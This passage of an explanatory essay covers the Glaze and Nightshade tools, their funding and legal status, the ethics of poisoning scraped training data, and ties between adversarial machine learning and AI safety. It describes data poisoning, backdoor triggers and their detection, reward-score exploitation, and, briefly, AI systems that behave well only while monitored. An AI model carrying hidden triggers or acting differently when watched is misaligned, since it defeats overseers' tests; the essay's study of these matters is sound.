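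Checking applicants limits the load, but it does little to keep Glaze from attackers, who can download the desktop program without an invitation.

The desktop program needs support too. Soon after its release, someone anonymously added it to a list of user-reported viruses, and computers began to flag it as malware. New graphics cards required a new version. In the first three months, the team also examined two public attempts to defeat Glaze, neither of which worked in its tests. One imitated a style from a single picture, and the other repeatedly smoothed the pixels.

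The 2024 attack, noisy upscaling, was more serious. Hönig and colleagues told the lab about it before publishing, as the car researchers had done with General Motors. This gave the team time to prepare version 2.1, which The Glaze Project announced for the same day as its public response.

### How many people use the tools?

People downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times in its first five days, according to TIME's profile *Ben Zhao* (2024). By that September, almost eight months after its release, the total was nearly a million, so roughly a quarter of the downloads came in those five days. Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, reported a similar total for Nightshade and a much higher one for Glaze.

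| Date | Glaze downloads | Nightshade downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | More than 740,000 | Not yet released | Shan and colleagues |
| July 2023 | 1 million | Not yet released | Shan and colleagues |
| 2024 | 3.75 million | Just under 1 million | Claire Fu |
| March 2025 | More than 5 million | More than 2 million | Chicago magazine |

University of Chicago Magazine later reported almost seven million downloads of Glaze. Zhao's biography at LightBox Expo lists more than 13 million downloads across 170 countries for the two tools combined.

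These figures come from the lab, and they count downloads, not people. Someone who installed Glaze in 2023 and downloaded four updates could appear five times, and someone who tried it once and gave up also counts. The desktop program contacts the lab only to check periodically for new versions. Counting those checks would give a better estimate of how many copies are in use, but not of how many pictures artists have protected. The number of pictures matters most for Nightshade, because it needs many altered pictures of the same thing.

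### Why the code is closed

Glaze is free, but The Glaze Project keeps its source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. Much of the method is public, because Shan and colleagues published the formula and anyone can download Stable Diffusion's encoder. The private code includes details that change between versions, such as exactly how Glaze 2.1 resists noisy upscaling. An attacker with those details could look for weaknesses in the calculation instead of guessing from the finished pictures.

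Security researchers have long objected to defences that depend on a secret design, because the secret may leak and, until it does, only the makers can examine the design properly. Outsiders can rebuild Glaze from the paper, as Cao and colleagues did to test IMPRESS, but nobody knows how well the copy matches the original. They can also run the released program and study its output, as Hönig and colleagues did. This shows whether an attack works, but it doesn't let them change one part of Glaze at a time to find out why it protects one artist well and another hardly at all.

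Closed code has not prevented the most effective attacks, because noisy upscaling, BridgePure and LightShed all work on protected pictures without the source code. Keeping the code closed may have discouraged other attacks, but so far it seems to have hindered independent testing more than removal of the protection.

The lab could answer part of the objection without publishing the code. With each release, it could publish protected copies of the same pictures, with the artists' consent, and the results of the same imitation tests. Researchers could then compare versions, and attackers would gain little because they can already make protected copies themselves.

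### Who pays

Shan and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the American military's research agency, in both the Glaze and Nightshade papers. The DARPA money for Glaze came from GARD, a programme for making machine learning harder to deceive. Researchers need strong attacks to test defences, which may explain why such a programme helped to pay for a tool that deceives models.

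Zhao says that Glaze has no business model, subscription or startup behind it, and that research grants cover WebGlaze. Grants usually pay for new research over a fixed period, but a service needs money for as long as people use it. Expiring cloud credits and volunteers are a weak basis for a lasting service. Claire Fu says some media companies have shown interest in supporting further work on Nightshade, and schoolchildren in Washington, D.C. held a bake sale for Glaze and Nightshade.

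Working against image generators may also make other funding harder to get. Zhao told Chicago magazine that conversations at conferences had become awkward, because Google, Meta and other companies that invest in generative AI also fund much academic research. Zhao has received faculty awards from Google, Amazon and Facebook, according to *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*, IEEE's announcement of his talk on 30 September 2026.

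On 25 December 2025, The Glaze Project announced ETCH ("Ethnical [presumably Ethical] Technology and Computing for Humanity"), the nonprofit whose president is Zhao. A nonprofit can accept donations and employ permanent staff, which would suit a service better than a series of research grants. But ETCH's stated purpose is advocacy, and it is not clear whether it will run Glaze.

### Studies of what else artists can do

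The lab has also studied problems that a cloak does not solve, such as how to tell human art from generated images. This matters to clients who have paid for original work and to organizers of competitions that ban AI. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues compared automatic detectors with crowdworkers, thousands of professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting generated images. The artist Reid Southen, a Glaze collaborator, was a co-author.

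The best commercial detector and the 13 experienced artists both did very well but made different mistakes. Adversarial perturbations could mislead the detector, while the artists more often mistook human work for AI-generated work. The researchers therefore recommended using both. An artist can lose a commission over a false accusation, so a client should not rely on one expert's judgment alone.

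*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined how artists can keep AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages and pictures, off their websites. It was a joint study with Stefan Savage's group in San Diego, which had earlier worked with Washington on the car attacks. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Artists wanted this control, but many did not know the file existed or could not edit it on their hosting service. Some crawlers also ignored it. Blocking crawlers at the network level worked better but also had limits.

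Zhao had made a similar complaint about lists where artists can ask companies not to use their work. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, he called them a "mirage of consent" because an artist has no technical way to prove that a company broke its promise. The crawler study is better evidence for part of this view than his remark, since researchers can observe whether a crawler obeys a website's instructions.

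Writers, dancers, composers and voice actors have asked the lab for tools of their own. Chicago magazine reports that the researchers first ask each group what it needs, as they did with the artists. Lovelace reports in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity* that Zhao has since started work on detecting AI music.

### After the students graduate

In the abstract for the September 2026 talk, Zhao argued that researchers should be accountable for both their results and how people deploy them. He described the lab's research as "driven by stakeholders", including artists, unions, lawyers and legislators.

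Academic prizes mostly reward the earlier part of that work. The Glaze paper won a distinguished paper award and the Internet Defense Prize at USENIX Security in August 2023, five months after the tool's release and before the strongest attacks appeared. Researchers can publish a paper about a new tool, but rarely one about a year spent answering emails or repairing an old tool. In 2024 Zhao accepted the Community Impact Award from the Concept Art Association, which represents the people the tools were for, and wrote that it meant more than any other award the team had received.

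Running a public tool does not seem to have harmed Shawn Shan's career. Shan wrote the algorithm behind Glaze as a doctoral student, became *MIT Technology Review*'s Innovator of the Year in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at Dartmouth. He told Claire Fu that he planned to keep improving both tools. But a new professor has to teach, find funding and publish research, and usually gets little credit for maintaining a program from a former lab. His success is also weak evidence about the careers of students who spent their time on support and did not lead a prize-winning paper.

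If maintenance stopped, pictures that artists had already protected would keep whatever protection they had. The desktop program might keep working for years on old computers, but it would fall behind new generators and attacks. WebGlaze would work only while someone kept its server running. Because the code is closed, outside programmers could not take over, as they often do when the makers of open software leave. The lab could reduce this risk by arranging for ETCH or another group to receive the code and permission to maintain it.

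Heather Zheng said on the podcast in 2024 that she hoped nobody would need Glaze or Nightshade in two or three years, because the law would protect artists instead. A small lab could reasonably plan a temporary service on that basis, but if legal protection took longer to arrive, users would need the lab to keep the service running.

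## Is poisoning scraped training data legitimate self-defence?

Zheng hopes the law will replace Nightshade, which leaves open whether artists may fairly use it in the meantime. The Chicago team's argument for using it starts with consent. An artist can join an opt-out list or put a no-crawl instruction on a website, but a company can ignore both with "zero consequences", the team said in a statement quoted by the Indian technology news site MediaNama. Zhao complained that outsiders can't prove a company broke its word.

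Nightshade is meant to penalise developers who train models on artists' pictures without permission. The altered picture stays on the artist's page and affects only models whose developers copy it and train on it. Zheng told Big Brains that a company that uses data ethically has nothing to fear. The team says it wants to make unlicensed data more expensive so that companies choose to pay for licences, and that it does not aim to break models.

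Zhao also argued that poisoning could give small owners bargaining power. By 2024 some websites had begun to license their content to AI companies, but he thought that if a small owner refused a nominal fee, the company would take the work anyway. If scraped data were unreliable, the company would lose something when an owner refused.

Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. The hot sauce hurts only the thief, but poisoned training data can also affect the AI company's customers. People usually accept harm done in self-defence if the target is doing something wrong to the defender, no milder remedy would work, the harm is proportionate, and bystanders are spared as far as possible.

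### Is training on scraped pictures a wrong?

According to Williams's summary of 5 November 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. The dispute is mostly about fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

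The first appeals court ruling came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and rejected the fair-use defence. The tool was meant to compete with Westlaw. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

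Two trial judges in California had sided mostly with AI companies in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026). The US Copyright Office had likewise concluded in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

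Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. A settlement sets no precedent, and this one concerned pirated books, so it is of little help with pictures on public web pages. The artists' own lawsuit against Stability AI and other companies is more relevant. A judge let their claims proceed in August 2024, according to Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning*, but ruled only that the claims were plausible enough to test.

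Some commentary on the Ross ruling goes further than the court did. Mills presents the ruling as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, takes the view stated in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. If other courts adopted the rule Mills describes, Nightshade might help artists indirectly, because any licensing it encouraged would be evidence of such a market.

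The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For work posted online, the owner should make the reservation in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. But owners cannot use a reservation to stop research organisations and cultural heritage institutions from mining their work for scientific research. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied this research exception to LAION, the nonprofit whose picture collections Stable Diffusion's developers used. A Nightshade picture would corrupt the data of a researcher who had a legal right to copy it just as it would corrupt an infringer's.

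Scraping can be wrong even if it is legal. In an article on an Australian research centre's website, T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, and a co-author defend poisoning as a response to an intrusion on the "fundamental moral rights" of artists and users (Thomson). Zhao gives the example of the painter Kelly McKernan, whose name Midjourney suggested to users as a style and whose income then fell sharply within a year. His account doesn't establish that the image generator caused the fall. It also describes imitation by name, which Nightshade does not prevent.

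### Are there milder remedies?

Suing is a milder response than poisoning, but the artist has to prove that the model was trained on their work. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) describes a study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built two dozen image generators, trained on between a few hundred and hundreds of thousands of pictures, and examined how the output changed when they removed particular pictures, people or artists from the training data. Removals had less effect on models trained on more pictures. A large model might produce an image that looks like one artist's work even if it had never trained on that artist's work.

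This supports the team's claim that outsiders can't detect a broken promise from a model's output. But a court can order a company to disclose its records, and anyone can search a public collection, so an artist may still be able to prove that a company copied a picture. The study also weakens Zhao's bargaining argument, because if a large model hardly needs any one artist, a company can discard that artist's poisoned pictures and lose almost nothing. Zheng partly accounts for this by calling Nightshade a "collective" form of copyright protection that works only at scale.

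Other remedies depend on the company's good faith or have drawbacks for the artist. Artists who keep their work offline lose commissions, and Glaze protects a style but does not stop anyone from training on a picture. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, proposes changing robots.txt so that a site can allow search engines but refuse crawlers that collect training data, though it acknowledges that some companies would ignore the new instruction too. It also notes that engineers have spent decades building software to stop the public from copying work owned by large corporations, but have made little similar effort for individual artists.

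An artist who has posted a clear refusal and seen crawlers ignore it therefore has a good claim to have run out of options milder than poisoning. Posting a refusal is the mildest option, so an artist who has never done it can't yet make that claim.

### Proportion and bystanders

Nightshade's target is odd for a defensive tool. The artist objects to the use of a picture, but the poison changes what a model draws for anyone who asks for a dog, and no artist has a claim to dogs as a subject. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) described the tool as a way to "penalize" developers without a lawsuit. A penalty is harder to justify than a defence because the person who imposes it has also judged the case. MediaNama reports that the team itself called Glaze defensive and Nightshade offensive, and that web users have complained that Nightshade amounts to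 a cyberattack.

The harm from poisoning seems small, since no commercial model is known to have been damaged. A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat loses a few seconds. Poisoning therefore seems a proportionate response to a threat to someone's livelihood, at least while the damage stays that slight.

A bigger problem is that poison can also affect bystanders who never took the work from the artist. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and generative AI, explains that US laws against computer trespass typically apply only to the party that scrapes the data, and that only copyright extends to people who receive it later. A student who downloads a public collection years from now could train on Nightshade pictures without having scraped anything. The Nightshade team could answer that the student is also using the pictures without permission. That reply is fair where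 the law or good manners require permission, but not where a research exception applies or the artist would gladly have agreed.

Nightshade seems to harm archives and accessibility tools less than some alternatives do. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, defends crawling because journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive depend on it, and objects to websites that block all crawlers. An archive can still copy a picture altered with Nightshade, and people can still view it, although the altered version may be the only one that survives. Blind readers rely on the text descriptions that websites attach to pictures. The crude attack with false captions would mislead them if artists used it on public pages, but Nightshade works with accurate captions and seldom confuses captioning software.

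Malicious people could also use Nightshade, for instance to spoil a competitor's model or attach an insulting image to somebody's name. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) addresses a far worse possibility, in which an attacker poisons an advanced AI system so that it secretly serves the attacker's bid for power. Someone capable of that would not need Nightshade. Releasing Nightshade mainly helps less skilled troublemakers, and it also gives developers something to test their filters on.

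Foerster and others have warned that weak protection may mislead artists. The Chicago team did say at the launch that Nightshade was unlikely to stay future-proof. A company can detect and clean pictures treated with Glaze or Nightshade, but three researchers at Monash University in Australia wrongly wrote that such pictures "can't be used as training data", in an article republished by Stuff (2026).

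An artist could answer several of these objections by announcing which pictures carry Nightshade, so that the student and the researcher would know to leave them out. This would still work for artists who only want their pictures kept out of training, because, as Shan and colleagues point out, a company that filters them out has in effect done what the artists asked. Artists who want to damage a model would lose nearly all of the effect, since the company could filter out the poisoned pictures before training.

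### Does it deter anyone?

The team hopes to deter scraping by adding what Roberts (2024), in *Nightshade “poisons” AI models that scrape artwork without permission*, describes as a small price on each unauthorised picture. Whether that works depends on the size of the price. A company that wants $N$ pictures should prefer to license them if

$$N\ell < Nc + pD + R$$

Here $\ell$ is the price of licensing one picture, and $c$ is the cost of screening one for poison. The chance that poison gets through and spoils a round of training is $p$, and the cost of repairing that damage is $D$. The expected cost of lawsuits is $R$.

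None of these numbers is public, so the following ones are assumptions. Suppose the company wants two billion pictures and can screen each for a hundredth of a cent. Screening then costs

$$2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.0001 = \$200{,}000$$

Even at one cent per picture, licensing costs $20 million, a hundred times the $200,000 cost of scraping. A 1% chance of damage that costs $10 million to repair raises the expected cost of scraping by $100,000, to $300,000, so the company will still scrape.

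Changing the assumptions about poison doesn't easily reverse this. Screening alone would have to cost more than a cent per picture to do so. New versions of Nightshade could force the company to screen everything again, but ten rounds would still cost only $2 million. If repairs cost $100 million, the chance of damage would have to be about 20%, and LightShed's results suggest that a good detector would keep it far lower. John Bambenek, a security specialist quoted in AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art*, calls the protection of intellectual property a "game of whack-a-mole". As with Fawkes, the company can respond after the pictures have been protected.

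Lawsuits matter much more than Nightshade. A 1% chance of paying $1.5 billion, the size of the *Bartz* settlement, adds $15 million to the expected cost of scraping. A 1.5% chance adds $22.5 million, which is enough to make licensing cheaper than scraping even if nobody uses Nightshade.

The company could also license only the poisoned pictures. If those were 1% of the total, or 20 million, licensing them would cost $200,000. Cleaning them would cost about $11,000, at one second each on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, and discarding them would cost nothing. Artists gain bargaining power only if the company badly wants those particular pictures and cannot clean them. That might be true of a large studio's whole catalogue, or of a new subject that few people have drawn.

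Poisoning might deter small developers more than large ones. If a detector costs $100,000 to build, a company with two billion pictures spends 0.005 cents per picture, while a university group with a million spends ten cents. A free, shared detector would remove most of that difference. Without one, poisoning puts the heaviest burden on the developers least able to pay for licences, many of whom earn nothing from the artists' work.

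### Could the law reach the artist?

No one is known to have sued or prosecuted an artist for posting a Nightshade picture. The most relevant US law is again the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. "Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" had examined how the act applies to altered road signs. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) concluded that poisoning probably violates, at least on the face of it, the act's rule against transmitting information or code to intentionally damage a computer. The act defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of a system or its data, so teaching a model a false meaning for "dog" may well count.

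But they had in mind a registered user who sends false feedback to a service that retrains on it. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations. In 2016, internet users taught it to post racist messages. An artist, by contrast, posts pictures on their own page, and the AI company's crawler fetches them. A prosecutor could argue that the web server transmits the pictures, but would also have to prove that the artist intended damage. That would be hard if the artist had posted a notice asking companies not to train on the work, and easier if the artist had boasted of trying to wreck a model. The company would also have to show that this artist's pictures, among thousands, had caused the harm.

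Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to narrow another part of the act, the rule on exceeding authorised access, and in 2021 it did. Someone who is allowed to use a computer no longer breaks that rule just by using it for a purpose the owner forbids. The decision did not change the rule on damage.

The Monash researchers think individual poisoners may face criminal penalties under US or UK law, and that poisoning would probably breach AI companies' terms of service. But an artist who has no account with a company has not agreed to its terms. A commentary on Lawfare argues that manipulating a chatbot with carefully written prompts already violates the US act. That argument doesn't carry over easily to a picture on a web page, because someone prompting a chatbot types directly into the company's system. All of this is opinion, and no court has ruled on it.

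The Monash researchers argue that poisoning, even if illegal, may be justified as civil disobedience when companies harm people's rights with the state's approval. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system. But Rawls also required it to be public, and expected those who break the law to accept the consequences. Posting secretly altered pictures from anonymous accounts meets neither requirement, though artists who openly label their poisoned work come closer.

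### Mazes for crawlers and poisoned text

Some website owners waste crawlers' computing time instead of corrupting a model. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads only crawlers that ignore no-crawl instructions into a maze of generated pages. Cloudflare said it filled the pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. This spares bystanders better than Nightshade does, because people who later receive the data get nothing harmful. It also makes the crawler's operator pay for computing each time the crawler ignores the instructions, although a crawler that learns to recognise the maze can leave. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, builds a similar maze but can also fill it with nonsense text intended to harm models.

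Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, goes much further. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links collect code with deliberate errors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and want "to inflict damage" on it. The Chicago team's argument doesn't cover this, because the organisers are not protecting any particular work and a licence would not satisfy them. If the errors did get into a model, they could end up in software used by people who had never scraped anything.

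Others poison ordinary text. The Reddit group r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on current web pages, so this one probably repeated a false claim from a web page rather than from corrupted training data.

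False text can do more harm than a distorted image, because readers may act on it. AIhub (2025) describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to spread harmful errors. The Monash researchers, who are sympathetic to poisoning, accept that people trust AI systems too much and that poisoning could therefore add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, also warns of "collateral damage".

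Marcin Wilkowski, who writes a Polish blog on digital humanities, doubts in *AI poisoning* (2026) that such pranks count as resistance. His example is Google's AI summaries, which in February described a cat in a top hat that spoke Cantonese. The prank did not protect anyone's pictures or give Google a reason to pay for them. He thinks tricks like this easily expose the limits of AI systems but do little against the exploitation of creative work.

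## How do these groups relate to AI safety and alignment?

Researchers at Michigan, Washington and Chicago usually mean something different by "safety" than AI safety researchers do. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, meant road safety. They chose road signs partly because signs "play an important role in transportation safety", and they treated any misreading of a stop sign as a risk.

The Chicago tools protect people from what companies do with their pictures. In IEEE's announcement of his September 2026 talk, Zhao describes an agenda to protect those most vulnerable to "harms produced by generative AI, both intentional and not". Shan and colleagues justify Nightshade by pointing to the "power asymmetry" between AI companies and the people whose work they use.

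In a third sense, safety means that an AI system's own aims or behaviour do no harm, even if nobody attacks it. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue what people actually want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early agenda, describes an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. The robot might cover up the mess or disable its own vision to earn the reward.

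Studying stop signs or paintings doesn't show what these researchers think about alignment. Some of them use the vocabulary of both adversarial machine learning and AI safety. For example, Evtimov and colleagues list "AI safety and robustness" among the skills of the team that attacked machine learning systems at Microsoft.

### With and without an attacker

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. They compare safety to protecting a message from noise and security to protecting it from an attacker. In a simplified version, Alice sends Bob the number 4217 and the sum of its digits, 14. If noise turns the 2 into a 7, the digits add up to 19 and Bob notices. An attacker who changes the number can change the sum too, so Alice and Bob need a check that depends on a secret key.

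A car may therefore drive safely in ordinary traffic and still be easy to hack. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a different distinction. Threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, while a safety assessment looks for harm the system itself may cause. The paper treats an attack as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include security.

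The fields also began with different evidence. Kohno's group could buy a car and show what an attacker could already do to it. Lin and colleagues recount that early AI safety research was largely about hypothetical systems far more capable than any that existed. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could study on existing systems.

Chicago's Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade don't fit neatly into either field because their adversary is the developer. In road-sign research and in alignment, the developer normally fixes the problem. A model could do exactly what its developer wants and still imitate an artist who objects, so solving alignment in that narrow sense wouldn't help the artist.

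Alignment researchers recognise this problem. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn that a system's goals may come from companies "that do not solely pursue the public interest". They discuss this briefly before turning to the technical problems that would remain even with ideal goals. The Chicago lab told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, following the security custom of warning those affected.

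### Funders and conferences

| Work | Funders named | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs, Eykholt and colleagues | National Science Foundation (NSF), Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, UW Tech Policy Lab, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and others | CVPR, a computer vision conference |
| Nightshade, Shan and colleagues | NSF and DARPA's GARD programme | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy |
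| Safety agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues | NSF and Open Philanthropy | Online |
| Safety and security, Lin and colleagues | NSF and Schmidt Sciences | Online |

The NSF supported all four, so both fields have received public research money. Private funding differs more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long been one of the main funders of alignment research but isn't among the funders named in the road-sign and Nightshade papers, though two papers are too few to show a general pattern.

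The three groups published most of their attacks and tools at security conferences such as USENIX Security, where reviewers expect a threat model. Alignment researchers more often publish at machine learning conferences or post their work online. The newer IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning brings some of these researchers together, and Zhao has served on its steering committee.

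### Robustness without an enemy

Amodei and colleagues included robustness among their five problems, but they mainly discussed failures that involve no attacker. In their example, a robot learns to clean a factory and then uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. They wanted a system to do well in unfamiliar conditions, or at least to detect when it was doing badly and act cautiously or ask for help. They listed attacks as a related problem. They also noted that researchers in cyber-physical systems, Prakash's field, had done little with modern machine learning. The road-sign paper came out the following year.

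By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had made attacks part of the safety agenda. They suggested, among other things, that a car could compare data from its sensors and look for inconsistencies. Michigan's attack using an altered traffic cone, published the same year, exposed a weakness in this idea. The camera and the LiDAR both missed the cone, so comparing them would not have revealed an inconsistency.

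Hendrycks and colleagues also explained why robustness matters when nobody intends an attack. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train one network to score results and another to earn high scores. The score can be written as

$$\hat R(a)=R(a)+e(a)$$

Here $a$ is an answer, $R$ is its true value and $e$ is the scoring network's error. Suppose an honest answer is worth 8 and scores 8. A flattering answer is worth 3, but the network overrates it by 6, so it scores 9 and is chosen instead. Searching for the highest score therefore partly selects for answers that the network overrates, much as an attacker searches for pixels that mislead a classifier.

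This is probably the closest technical link between the stop-sign stickers and alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that scoring networks need adversarial robustness and regular checks for loopholes. However, a model optimised for high scores isn't limited to adding a sticker or changing each pixel slightly, so a defence that works only against such limited changes may not help much.

### Testing against an opponent who adapts

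Both fields need tests in which the opponent knows about the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year, and got past seven of them. Those seven had made the gradients useless to an attacker, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. Michigan's researchers later met a similar obstacle in Apollo's grid of LiDAR cells and overcame it with a smooth approximation.

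In alignment, the adapting opponent may be the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while they were monitored and behaved differently afterwards. An AI system that behaves well only during tests would pass any test it could recognise. Yet according to *Agentic AI Security* (2025), most researchers who evaluate defences for AI agents still use fixed attacks.

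### Finding a hidden trigger

The Chicago lab worked on backdoors, one of the problems on the 2021 agenda, before it built any of its protective tools. *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Wang, Yao, Shan, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, introduced a way to find backdoors in image classifiers. In slides for the paper, Wang shows a network that normally reads road signs correctly but labels stop, yield and do-not-enter signs "speed limit" when they carry the backdoor's trigger.

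Neural Cleanse doesn't need to know the trigger. For each label $t$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to any picture:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,J\big(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ sets where the patch goes and $\Delta$ sets its colours. The calculation closely resembles the one RP2 uses for stickers, but here a defender uses it to inspect a network.

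A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so that label should need an unusually small patch. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method measures whether a patch size is unusual. The method finds the median patch size, then the median distance from that size, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD.

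Suppose five labels need patches of 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 80, so the MAD is 10. The label with the 20-pixel patch has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4. Wang and colleagues regard anything above 2 as suspicious. The developer can then retrain the network to ignore the patch.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the method can raise a false alarm by finding a working trigger for a label that nobody poisoned. One reconstructed trigger looked like an actual airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable label for it. The search can also get stuck and miss the kind of backdoor it was designed to find. The computing time grows with the number of labels, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

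Alignment researchers could try to reconstruct the trigger for a language model's hidden behaviour, but they would need a different search, because the model has no short list of labels to check and the behaviour might be a long series of actions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest planting hidden behaviour to check whether a detector finds it.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Some of the strongest criticism of this research came from within machine learning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games". Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author. Their examples show why attackers seldom need an undetectable change. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter,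 because viewers don't mind the cropping.

They also criticised the stop-sign attack because someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

The point about fallen signs is a good reason not to make a sign classifier less accurate just so it resists stickers. It is a weaker objection to the attack as research, because researchers learn nothing about how networks fail from a fallen sign. It also doesn't apply to fake signs, which spatial memorization makes more effective against some cars.

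Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, added evidence from companies. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, could block most attacks. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors. The winners made only 320 queries but were the last of the top four teams to submit their solution, so the number of queries may not reflect how much work an attack takes. The researchers found no evidence of attackers using gradients, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove nobody did.

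Later work mostly supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the systems aren't built to answer their queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on real cloud services succeed less often than the published rates of over 95%.

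Attackers can find weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Gradients mainly make this search more efficient, so a gradient attack in the laboratory can reveal a weakness that a criminal without gradients might find after more attempts.

In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculated when a robust model is worth having. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors cost the same, and leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is better only when

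$$z<pA$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. Robust training can also take more than 100 times as much computing as ordinary training. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to change the system around the model instead of making the model robust.

They acknowledge that an error under attack can cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs $k$ times as much, their assumptions give

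$$z<\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With $k=100$, the robust model would be worth having even if its accuracy fell to about 47%. Nobody would build a car with accuracy that low, but the example shows how much the choice of model depends on how harmful the worst errors are. Alignment researchers worry most about rare failures that do enormous harm, so advice for a typical company may not suit them.

Hendrycks and other safety researchers gave adversarial robustness their lowest rating for neglectedness because it was already among the most researched topics at leading conferences. They thought robustness to unforeseen attacks deserved more attention.

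### People who work in both fields

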